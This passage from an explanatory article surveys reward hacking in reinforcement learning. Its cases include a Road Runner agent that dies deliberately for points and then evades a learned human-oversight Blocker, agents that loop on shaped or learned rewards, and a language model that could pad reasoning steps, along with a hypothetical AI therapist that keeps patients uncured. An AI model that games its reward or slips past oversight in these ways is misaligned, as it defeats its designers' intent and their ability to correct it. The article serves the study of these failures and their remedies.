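For this reason, *Road Runner* is only partly comparable to *CoastRunners*. The loop scores more than the agent can currently earn by playing as intended, but it may not beat skilled play. Saunders and colleagues call it a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. Toromanoff and colleagues list a world record of 2,038,100 points, about 30 times Rainbow's 66,593. Repeating the first level for a few thousand points is therefore an optimisation failure. It is unknown whether the highest-scoring policy would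 also avoid deliberate deaths.

### Human intervention in Road Runner

Saunders and colleagues tried to stop the deaths with a human overseer. They counted any lost life on the first level as a catastrophe. Preventing one takes no particular skill, because the overseer only has to see that the coyote is about to touch the player and choose a safe move.

Two of the researchers did this work themselves, watching a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Before each move took effect, the overseer saw the situation and the agent's proposed action. If the action would lead to a death, the overseer substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The program recorded every situation and action, labeled by whether the overseer had stepped in.

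The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. For *Road Runner*, its training data came from 20,000 frames. They set it to block too often rather than miss a death. It then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed. The agent learned with A3C, a close relative of A2C, from unclipped rewards.

The agent rarely died at first, but after 16 million frames its death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no supervision. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looked different from the examples in the training data, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to detect the danger.

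The researchers went back to the 20,000 frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained the Blocker again.

| Supervision in *Road Runner* | Deaths per frame on the first level | Roughly one death every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The corrected version cut deaths to a fiftieth of the unsupervised rate, but there would still be about 100 deaths per million frames. Saunders and colleagues had hoped for none. They prevented every catastrophe in two other games, *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where they had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognise. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker stopped even an agent that had previously earned rewards for going there.

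A player can die in many more ways in *Road Runner*, and the exploit gives the agent an incentive to keep trying them. If the Blocker misses a death, the agent can earn extra points, and training then makes it repeat that death. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

They also noticed that when deaths and reward rise together, it is a sign that the agent is dying on purpose to gain reward. The death rate had spiked a few times before the agent found the new exploit, but the reward fell during those spikes, so the agent was probably just playing badly.

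A large penalty without blocking did not solve the problem. For *Road Runner*, the researchers made the penalty 15,000 points larger than the best return the agents had achieved, so dying deliberately could not be worthwhile. The deaths became less common but did not appear to be falling towards zero. In *Pong*, the researchers traced the remaining failures to forgetting, which Lipton and colleagues had tried to solve with their fear model. An agent that was still learning attempted a forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. When the researchers froze its network and made it always choose its most likely action, it attempted none. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place while the agent is learning.

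Human labour limits the method. The time a person must spend is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. In *Pong*, this came to

$$0.8\ \text{seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might produce only one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. Training a Blocker for the few failures that remain therefore takes longer when the agent is safer.

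The experiment shows that blocking can suppress a loop, but it doesn't show that blocking leads the agent to the intended goal. Saunders and colleagues measured deaths and reward, and they don't say how well the agent learned to play the second level.

### Where wider exploration helps and where it doesn't

An agent that refuses to serve in *Tennis* needs experience of winning points. It can get this through exploration, and playing will then earn it more reward than refusing to serve. In *CoastRunners*, however, wider exploration might only help the agent find the lagoon sooner.

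More exploration could improve an agent's behaviour at first and then make it worse. Suppose an agent scores 60 points by circling near the start, a full race earns 100, and the lagoon earns 120. With more exploration, the agent may learn to race, raising its score to 100. With still more, it finds the lagoon and stops racing. A researcher who ended training before that point would report a success, even though further training would raise the score and worsen the behaviour.

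The results from *Q\*bert* and *Road Runner* give some support to this concern. The best *Q\*bert* run averaged 8,000 points at the first checkpoint, after about a fifth of the computing time, and the best final result came from the bug. The *Road Runner* agent found its way around the Blocker only after 16 million frames. In both games, a short experiment would have missed the exploit. These agents had more training rather than a better exploration method, but both give an agent more chances to find an unintended source of points.

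In *Road Runner*, better exploration might help an agent master the second level, which would remove its incentive to die on the first. But it might also lead the agent to more kinds of death that the Blocker doesn't recognise.

In some games, even a very high score doesn't show that an agent has learned to play as intended. Agent57's average in *Krull* is more than twice the human record of 104,100. It may have learned to play the game exceptionally well, or it may have replaced a low-scoring loop with a higher-scoring one. To find out, researchers would need a separate measure of progress through the game, like the lap count that Leike and colleagues hid from their agents.

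## Rewards added to guide the agent, from bicycles to Montezuma's Revenge

The points that misled agents in *Kangaroo* and *CoastRunners* were part of the games. Researchers can create the same problem themselves through reward shaping, which means adding rewards for progress. They write these extra rewards by hand or train a neural network to supply them.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

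Suppose the reward was proportional to the distance gained. During half of each circle, the bicycle gets closer to a distant goal by the circle's width, 40 to 100 metres, and during the other half it loses the same distance without penalty. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, 10 to 25 laps earn as much as riding all the way there, and the agent can then keep circling to earn more. With enough time and little discounting, circling is the best policy under this reward, so this is a specification failure.

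Ng, Harada and Russell discussed a similar failure in soccer in 1999. In the retelling in Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), the designers wanted a robot player to score goals and added a reward for getting to the ball. The agent "vibrates", touching the ball repeatedly without trying to score. Parr points out that the two rewards are hard to balance. If a touch is worth 1 and a goal 100, an agent that touches the ball twice a second earns the value of a goal in 50 seconds. A smaller reward for touching makes this take longer, but the agent can still accumulate reward by touching the ball repeatedly.

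### Charging for lost progress

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids these loops. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The reason becomes clear from adding up the extra rewards over three steps, discounted in the usual way:

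$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After $T$ steps, the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. In an endless task with a discount factor below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the designer can make it zero by giving every final state a potential of 0. Either way, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal.

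A simple example has three states, A, B and C, arranged in a ring, with an exit from C to the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6.

| Move | Extra reward for progress only | Extra reward from potentials |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 |
| C back to A | 0 | −6 |
| Full lap | 6 | 0 |

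When the added reward is for progress only, each lap earns 3 points after subtracting the penalties for its three steps. Going straight to the goal earns 103 points, so an agent does better by circling 35 times, which earns 105. With potential-based shaping, each lap loses 3 points, as it would without shaping.

The discount factor in the formula matters. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out in practice. If the agent discounts by 0.99 but the designer pays the plain difference in potential, a lap from A brings an extra reward of

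$$3 + 0.99\times 3 - 0.99^2\times 6 \approx 0.09$$

Including the factor makes the extra reward zero. The agent can also keep extra reward when it reaches a final state. If it can die at C and C keeps its potential of 6, the agent keeps the 6 points it gained on the way there.

Replacing the arrow rewards with potential-based ones would also remove the reward for moving back and forth in Leike and colleagues' boat race. But a potential based on the boat's position would give no net reward for a full lap either, since the boat ends where it began. The designers would still need a separate reward for completing laps.

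Parr adds that the formula is necessary as well as sufficient. Any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy earns the most reward, even when that policy is not the one the designer intended. In *CoastRunners*, adding a potential that rose along the course would not make racing earn more reward than circling in the lagoon.

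The theorem also doesn't show that an agent will find the best policy. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two agents that store their value estimates in a table. One receives the extra rewards. The other doesn't, but its initial estimate for every action in state $s$ is higher by $\Phi(s)$. After a step with reward $r$, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

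$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)$$

The second agent's correction is

$$r+\gamma\max_b\big(Q(s',b)+\Phi(s')\big)-\big(Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big)$$

These are the same quantity. Given the same experience, the agents' estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both agents choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual exploration methods.

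Shaping therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is. If the guess equals the true value under the best policy, the agent needs to look only one step ahead to act well. In Klassen's example, each move on a grid has a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, so a reasonable guess for a state's value is −(number of steps to the goal)/0.8.

Wiewiora notes that if the guessed initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to reach the goal once. If the values are high enough and moves are predictable, the time is only polynomial.

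Potentials help some policy-gradient methods even less. If an agent judges an action by the total reward it receives afterwards, potentials change that total by $-\Phi(s_t)$, whichever action it chose. This change cancels when the agent compares actions in the same state, so the potentials can't lead it into a trap, but they don't guide it towards the goal either.

### Getting close to the goal and staying there

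A designer can give stronger guidance by rewarding the agent for finishing near the goal. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, tested a simple version in which the agent receives 1 at the end of an episode if it reached the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from the goal. Reaching the goal still gives the highest reward, so if the agent learns only to get close, the optimisation has failed.

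They tested this reward in a maze of 10 by 10 units, with the start near the bottom left and the goal near the top right. The agent received its own coordinates and the goal's, but it couldn't see the walls. It had 50 steps per episode. PPO learned to enter a corridor at the top of the maze, which brought it close to the goal but didn't lead there. It failed in all five training runs, despite an entropy bonus.

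PPO also failed with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot had to walk away from the goal to get around a wall, but any first attempt would have lowered its reward.

A third task shows that a distance reward can mislead an agent even when the agent never has to move away from the goal. The agent had to switch on cells in a 13 by 13 grid until they matched a target picture, and its distance from the goal was the number of cells that differed. If the picture has 20 lit cells, switching on a random cell in a blank grid reduces the distance only 12% of the time and increases it the other 88%. PPO quickly learned to avoid switching cells on and made no progress, much as agents in *Tennis* learned not to serve. In a *Minecraft* building task, agents stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes, apparently for the same reason.

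Trott and colleagues' solution, Sibling Rivalry, runs episodes in pairs with the same start and goal. Each episode treats the place where the other ended as somewhere to avoid. If $d$ is distance, $g$ the goal and $\bar g$ the other episode's end point, an unsuccessful episode that ends at $s$ earns

$$\min\big(0,\; -d(s,g)+d(s,\bar g)\big)$$

Suppose two episodes both end at a dead end 2 units from the goal. Each earns −2. If one instead ends 5 units from the goal and 4 units from the dead end, it earns −1, even though it is further from the goal. The other episode now earns 0, which would normally encourage the agent to return to the dead end. The method therefore leaves the episode that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless it reached the goal or the two episodes ended within a set distance of each other.

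This approach solved both mazes in all five runs. Two methods that learned without a distance reward were much less reliable. Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats the places an agent reached as if they had been its goals, succeeded in one run in the first maze. In the U-shaped maze, it found the goal in three runs but never performed well, and a curiosity method found the goal in two of five runs.

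However, Sibling Rivalry depends on its distance setting. The agent explored too much and made slow progress if the setting was too low, and returned to the corridor at the top if it was too high. In the longest U-shaped mazes, almost every other position scored worse than the dead end, and only a carefully chosen setting worked. A designer may therefore need trial and error to escape a trap that the distance reward created.

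### Learning a reward from judgements

Instead of writing a reward, a designer can train a neural network to predict which behaviour people prefer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this for nine Atari games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. A judge compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the one closer to the intended goal. The reward model, $\hat r$, learned to assign rewards to screens so that the preferred clip had the higher total. For two clips with totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is

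$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The agent started by imitating an expert's games and then trained on the learned reward, without access to the score. Every 100,000 steps, the judge compared new clips, and the reward model trained again. In most experiments, the judge was a program that chose the clip with more points. This let Ibarz and colleagues run many tests and compare the learned reward with the real score.

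| Game | Expert's average | Agent trained on the real score | Agent trained on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |

The learned reward worked fairly well in the first three games as long as the judge kept giving feedback. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In these three games, the new agents did much worse. As training went on, the reward they received rose dramatically while their real scores collapsed.

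Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe two of the resulting behaviours in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores rooms full of traps, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping towards the suspect and missing. Ibarz and colleagues show the same gap between predicted reward and real score in *Hero*, but don't describe what the agent was doing.

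The short clips may explain why agents got so much reward for almost reaching a goal. If an agent takes the key at the end of a clip, most of the clip shows it approaching the key. The judge's choice doesn't indicate which moment earned the points, so the reward model may give some reward to the approach. Suppose it gives 1 for taking the key and 0.1 for each step spent on the ladder nearby. An agent that stays on the ladder for 1,000 steps gets 100. Ibarz and colleagues likewise conclude that agents can exploit imprecisely timed rewards.

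These are specification failures in the learned reward, although the game's own points may be sound. The agent did well on the reward it received, so a better learner would probably stay on the ladder too.

### Judgements that made matters worse

Even with continuing feedback, the agent never learned to surface in *Seaquest*. The same failure occurred in the earlier experiments, but Ibarz and colleagues explain it differently. They had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty. The points from extra shooting outweighed this penalty, so running out of oxygen was worthwhile.

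The comparisons also didn't show how much more valuable it was to deliver a group of divers than to shoot a shark. A judge prefers 100 points to 10 just as they prefer 11 to 10, so a single choice, like a clipped reward, doesn't reveal the size of the difference.

People's judgements introduced further problems. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, human judges marked down clips in which the agent died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues expected this to help in difficult games, but it created "reward pits", in which agents repeated fruitless movements.

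Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continuing feedback, performance sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but the judge could then mark the new behaviour as bad. At their estimate of 750 comparisons an hour, a person would need about nine hours to make all 6,800, which covered less than 1% of what the agent experienced. The method worked because a sample is likely to include behaviour that the agent repeats often, though it might miss a rare but serious failure.

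### When a means pays better than the end

Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder as a confusion between two kinds of goal. Taking the key is a terminal goal, which the designer wants for its own sake. Climbing the ladder is an instrumental goal, which matters only because it leads to the key. They use an environment with three states to show how little confusion it takes to ruin the outcome:

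- In the common state, the agent earns 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$.
- In the halfway state, it earns −1. It can stay there or move to the goal.
- In the goal state, it earns a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state.

Suppose $M$ is 20 and the agent waits 98 steps on average before it can leave the common state. A full round then takes 100 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, an average of 0.19 per step. Staying in the halfway state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

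Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the halfway state a reward of $x$ instead of −1. Staying there earns $x$ per step, while a full round averages $(x+20)/100$ per step. Staying is better whenever $x$ exceeds about 0.2, only 1% of the reward for the goal. Above that value, the agent has no reason to collect the 20 points, because doing so sends it back to a long wait.

Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a mixture. If $r$ is the true reward of a state and $V$ is its value, meaning how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there under the best policy, the mistaken reward is equivalent to

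$$(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

In the example above, the halfway state's value is about 18.6 higher than the common state's, because the goal is one step away. A mixture with $\beta$ just above 6% is enough to make the agent stay in the halfway state. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share $\beta$, however small, the agent stays there if the goal's reward is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

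The same values are safe to use as potentials. With $\Phi = V$, the agent receives a reward when it enters the halfway state but loses it if it goes back. The danger comes from giving the agent the full value on every step it spends there, instead of rewarding only the change in value.

A learned reward can mix the two because people consider what will happen next. Someone who prefers a clip that ends on the ladder may expect the agent to take the key, but the standard training method assumes that the choice depended only on rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, the method learns $V$ itself, apart from a constant, given unlimited data, so more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the error.

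This explanation fits the "reward pits" that human judges created, but it is less convincing for the agent on the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs when freezing reward models, and they had only one run per game with human judges, so the frozen models were apparently trained with the simulated judge. That judge only counted points and had no foresight, but imprecisely timed rewards could have produced the same behaviour. In some runs, the researchers also automatically labelled expert clips as better than the agent's, which could have led the reward model to reward places along the expert's route.

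Marklund and colleagues suggest that part of the problem in *Private Eye* was a reward for nearly catching the suspect. They treat this as separate from confusing means and ends.

They also give a hypothetical example of the problem outside games, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists may ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system rewarded for each short success could keep setting one-minute exercises, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward.

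### Rewards from written instructions

A vision-language model is a neural network trained to relate images or video to text. It can measure how closely an agent's recent behaviour matches a written instruction such as "climb the ladder", and designers can use that measure as a reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* and found that the added rewards often made agents perform worse.

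The researchers tested agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the grid-based navigation task Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. All the agents used PPO. One reward model, Pixl2R, estimated whether the current image showed that the agent had completed an instruction. For comparison, the researchers tested a novelty reward, which encourages an agent to seek unfamiliar situations. The scores below measure how consistently agents completed the tasks, and higher is better.

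| Added reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrected Pixl2R | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected Pixl2R and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Pixl2R lowered the score in all three environments, halving it in Minigrid. Huang and colleagues mainly blame false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the goal was to take the key and leave the room, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. They also tended to concentrate on easy actions that earned reward, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglect the carefully timed moves needed to make progress.

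The similarity measure is partly responsible. In separate tests, the reward models still gave high scores after the researchers reversed a video, added "do not" to an instruction, or cut off half of a two-part task. An agent told to pick up a tool and repair a machine could therefore earn reward for only picking up the tool.

Huang and colleagues also compared false positives with false negatives, the missed rewards for correct behaviour. They made two faulty versions of an ideal reward model. One omitted some of the correct rewards, and the other added rewards of 0.1 at some locations on the map. The added rewards did more damage, even though the agent could collect each one only once. The comparison is not entirely even, because removing 20% of the correct rewards and adding false ones to 20% of the map are different amounts of error.

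Their correction gives a reward for an instruction only once, and only when the match is very close. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the model recognises too often. If the model classified 40% of the agent's previous steps as climbing a ladder, the reward for climbing one falls from 1 to 0.6.

Giving a reward only once removes the incentive to loop, but it doesn't make every reward useful. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, adding the corrected rewards to the novelty reward raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267. In Minigrid, they improved scores little over novelty alone, and in Crafter, agents did better without any reward from the vision-language model. The low scores show that false positives hold agents back, but they don't show how often agents became permanently trapped. To measure that, researchers would need to track whether agents kept repeating a rewarded mistake as training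 continued.

### Rewards for each step of reasoning

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that receives a reward for each step of a written mathematical solution. Suppose a second network scores each step from 0 to 1, and a correct final answer earns another 1. A correct solution with five steps, each scoring 0.9, earns 5.5. If the scores depend only on whether each step is correct, the language model can restate one step 20 times and earn 18 more. Even with a wrong final answer, the longer solution would then earn far more than the short, correct one.

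One remedy is to cap the total reward. The designer could subtract 0.9 from every step's score and set any positive result to zero. A repeated step that scores 0.9 then adds nothing, and a doubtful step that scores 0.5 lowers the total by 0.4. The model then has no reason to pad an answer, but it could learn to write as few steps as possible, like the agent that stopped switching cells in Trott and colleagues' grid.

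Another remedy is to have the scoring network estimate the chance that the solution so far leads to a correct answer and, as in potential-based shaping, reward each step by the change in that estimate. A step that raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 would earn 0.2, a repetition would earn nothing, and a mistake that then lowers it to 0.1 would earn −0.4. The designer would still have to set the estimate to zero at the end and base the final reward on the answer check. Otherwise, the agent would keep the reward it had accumulated for a convincing but wrong solution with an estimate of 0.95.

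## Escaping by exploring more widely

To use reward shaping, a designer has to know roughly what leads towards the goal. Exploration methods require less knowledge because they push an agent towards anything it hasn't tried. This helps only if something untried earns more reward than the trap, so exploration can correct an optimisation failure but not a specification failure.

### Novelty search

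Novelty search ranks policies by how much their behaviour differs from that of earlier policies. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2011 paper by Lehman and Stanley. Novelty search had outperformed reward-based methods in mazes and at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Both tasks had deceptive rewards, like the distance reward that led Trott and colleagues' agents into a dead end.

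The method needs a short description $b$ of what each policy did, such as where a walking robot ended up. It keeps past descriptions in an archive. A new policy's novelty is its average distance from the $k$ most similar entries:

$$N(b) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert b - b_j \rVert$$

Suppose three robots have walked into a dead end and stopped 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres from the start. A fourth that stops at 2.1 metres has a novelty of 0.07. A robot that stops at 1 metre has a novelty of 1.1, although it would earn the lowest reward if robots were rewarded for distance.

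Conti and colleagues added novelty to an evolution strategy, the method that found the *Q\*bert* bug by trying random variations of a neural network. If variation $i$ makes the random changes $\epsilon_i$, earns the score $f_i$ and has novelty $N_i$, the network's parameters $\theta$ change as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\eta}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w f_i + (1-w)N_i\big)\,\epsilon_i$$

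Here $n$ is the number of variations, $\sigma$ the size of the changes and $\eta$ the step size. The weight $w$ ranges from 0, where only novelty counts, to 1, where only the score counts. An adaptive version starts with $w=1$, lowers $w$ when the score stops improving, and raises it again once the score recovers.

In one test, a simulated humanoid earned reward for walking forwards, and a three-sided enclosure stood a short way in front of it. The version trained only on reward walked into the enclosure and stayed there in all ten runs. The version trained only on novelty avoided the trap but made slow progress, and a version that weighted reward and novelty equally did better than either. The version that adjusted this weighting during training did best. It walked into the enclosure at first, then gave novelty more weight until it got out.

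Without the enclosure, the score-only version beat both the novelty-only version and the equal mix, so exploration hurts performance when there is no trap to escape. The adaptive version performed about as well as the score-only one.

For Atari games, a policy's behaviour was described by the contents of the console's 128 memory cells at every step. The table shows median scores over five runs.

| Game | Score only | Novelty only | Equal mix | Adaptive mix |
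|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| *Frostbite* | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| *Bank Heist* | 140 | 50 | 130 | 153 |
| *Zaxxon* | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Seaquest*, the score-only agent sank to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. When trained on novelty alone, the agent learned to surface in all five runs, although its score barely rose. The novelty measure may have helped, because it added up differences over every step. Longer games therefore tended to count as more novel, and a submarine has to surface to survive for long.

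The adaptive version stayed underwater because it adjusted $w$ too slowly. It could lower $w$ by 0.05 every 50 generations, and training lasted 200 generations, so $w$ could fall only to about 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let $w$ change every 10 generations, the adaptive version did as well as the equal mix.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar situations

Novelty search scores a whole game at once, while other methods give the agent a bonus at each step for reaching an unfamiliar state. The simplest bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that state, but an Atari agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice.

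Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, get around this with two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent has seen and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus for a screen $s$ is the predictor's error:

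$$\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

The predictor's error is small for familiar kinds of screen and larger for unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on many zeros and a few examples of another digit. Its error on that digit fell as they added more examples of it.

They then gave the bonus to PPO agents. The agents' estimates of future bonuses included those from later games, so dying didn't cut off the reward for exploring. Their estimates of future game points stopped at the end of each game, because otherwise an agent could have collected a reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this forever.

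The bonus raised PPO's average score from 2,497 to 8,152 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, from 105 to 8,666 in *Private Eye* and from 0 to 1,859 in *Venture*. PPO found no treasure in *Pitfall* with or without the bonus. Some agents trained on the bonus alone scored 6,700 points in their best games of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because they had to collect keys and open doors to reach new rooms, which also earns points.

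A bonus can free an agent from a trap only if it is large enough and lasts long enough. In the fork game, the coin earns 50 points per episode, while a beginner on the ladder route averages about 10, so the bonus along that route must be worth more than 40 points per episode. It must also last until the agent reaches the 60-point goal in more than five out of six attempts, which is when the route starts to earn more than the coin without the bonus. If the bonus fades earlier, the agent goes back to the coin.

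### When the bonus becomes a trap

An agent can also get stuck collecting an exploration bonus. Burda and colleagues compared their method with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with that bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored only 400 points. Its actions were sometimes repeated at random, so it could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, and its prediction error stayed high however often it tried.

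Random network distillation avoids this problem because the target's output for a given screen never changes. But it can trap agents in another way. Once the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments kept earning a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

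The bonus also failed to draw agents away from an easy reward within the game. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. Two doors block the final room, so the agent must save two keys for them and leave two other doors shut, even though those are easier to find and opening them earns points immediately. The agents rarely did this. The best ones often found 22 of the level's 24 rooms but only occasionally finished the level.

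Researchers have since tried to make the bonus more consistent. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that equally new states can start with very different bonuses, and replaces the single target network with a random distribution of targets. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which lets researchers analyse how the bonus shrinks. These changes make the bonus a better measure of unfamiliarity, but the agent can still earn it in unfamiliar states that are useless.

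In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead penalize the agent for taking $k$ steps to reach a place it could have reached in fewer, provided those steps earned no reward. This would discourage pacing between two rooms, but it would do little to stop an agent from punching monkeys in *Kangaroo*, because the penalty doesn't apply to stretches in which the agent earns points.

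### NGU and Agent57: many policies with different bonuses

NGU is short for "Never Give Up". Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, designed it so that its bonus would not fade away. It multiplies two measures of novelty:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \min\big(\max(\alpha,1),\,5\big)$$

The count $n$ covers only the current episode, so visiting a familiar room earns a larger bonus again in the next one. NGU estimates $n$ from how closely the current state resembles earlier states in the episode. The factor $\alpha$ comes from random network distillation. It multiplies the bonus by up to five when the agent reaches a state that is new across all of its training, and falls to 1 as that state becomes familiar.

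NGU compares states using a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two screens. Anything the agent can't influence doesn't help with this prediction, so the network tends to ignore it. In a test maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step, NGU explored each branch and then backtracked. Agents that used only random network distillation learned to avoid the walls, but they could earn a bonus by moving between two squares because the colours kept changing.

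NGU trains 32 policies at once in a shared network. Policy $i$ maximises

$$\text{game reward} + \beta_i \times \text{bonus}$$

with weights $\beta_i$ from 0 to 0.3. The policy with no bonus has a discount factor of 0.997, and the one with the largest bonus has 0.99. Bonuses arrive often, so a short horizon is enough for collecting them, whereas game points may lie far ahead. If the joey in *Kangaroo* is 30 seconds away, the reward for reaching it keeps about 26% of its value with a factor of 0.997, compared with 1% at 0.99.

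NGU's reported scores come from its policy with no exploration bonus. Keeping that policy separate matters in *Pong*, where a version with a single policy and a fixed bonus weight of 0.3 averaged −9.4 points. NGU with 32 policies scored 19.6, and the underlying agent scored 20.9 without a bonus.

In *Pitfall*, where penalties teach many agents to stand still, NGU averaged 8,400 points. It crossed 14 rooms before finding its first treasure and explored an average of 46 rooms per game. Without the exploration bonus, its underlying agent, a version of R2D2, scored slightly below zero. In *Private Eye*, the bonus raised the average score from 32,500 to 100,000.

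The bonus seems to have helped in *Kangaroo* too, where R2D2 scored about the same as the corner-punching agents and NGU scored about two and a half times as much. But NGU also used a different learning rule from the original R2D2, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference.

*Agent57* (2020) describes NGU's successor, in which a controller adjusts the bonus weight and the discount factor during training. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 standard Atari games. It scored higher than NGU in *Pitfall* but lower in *Private Eye* and *Kangaroo*. Its training took 100 billion frames, which Fan calculates is equal to 52.7 years of continuous play.

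### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

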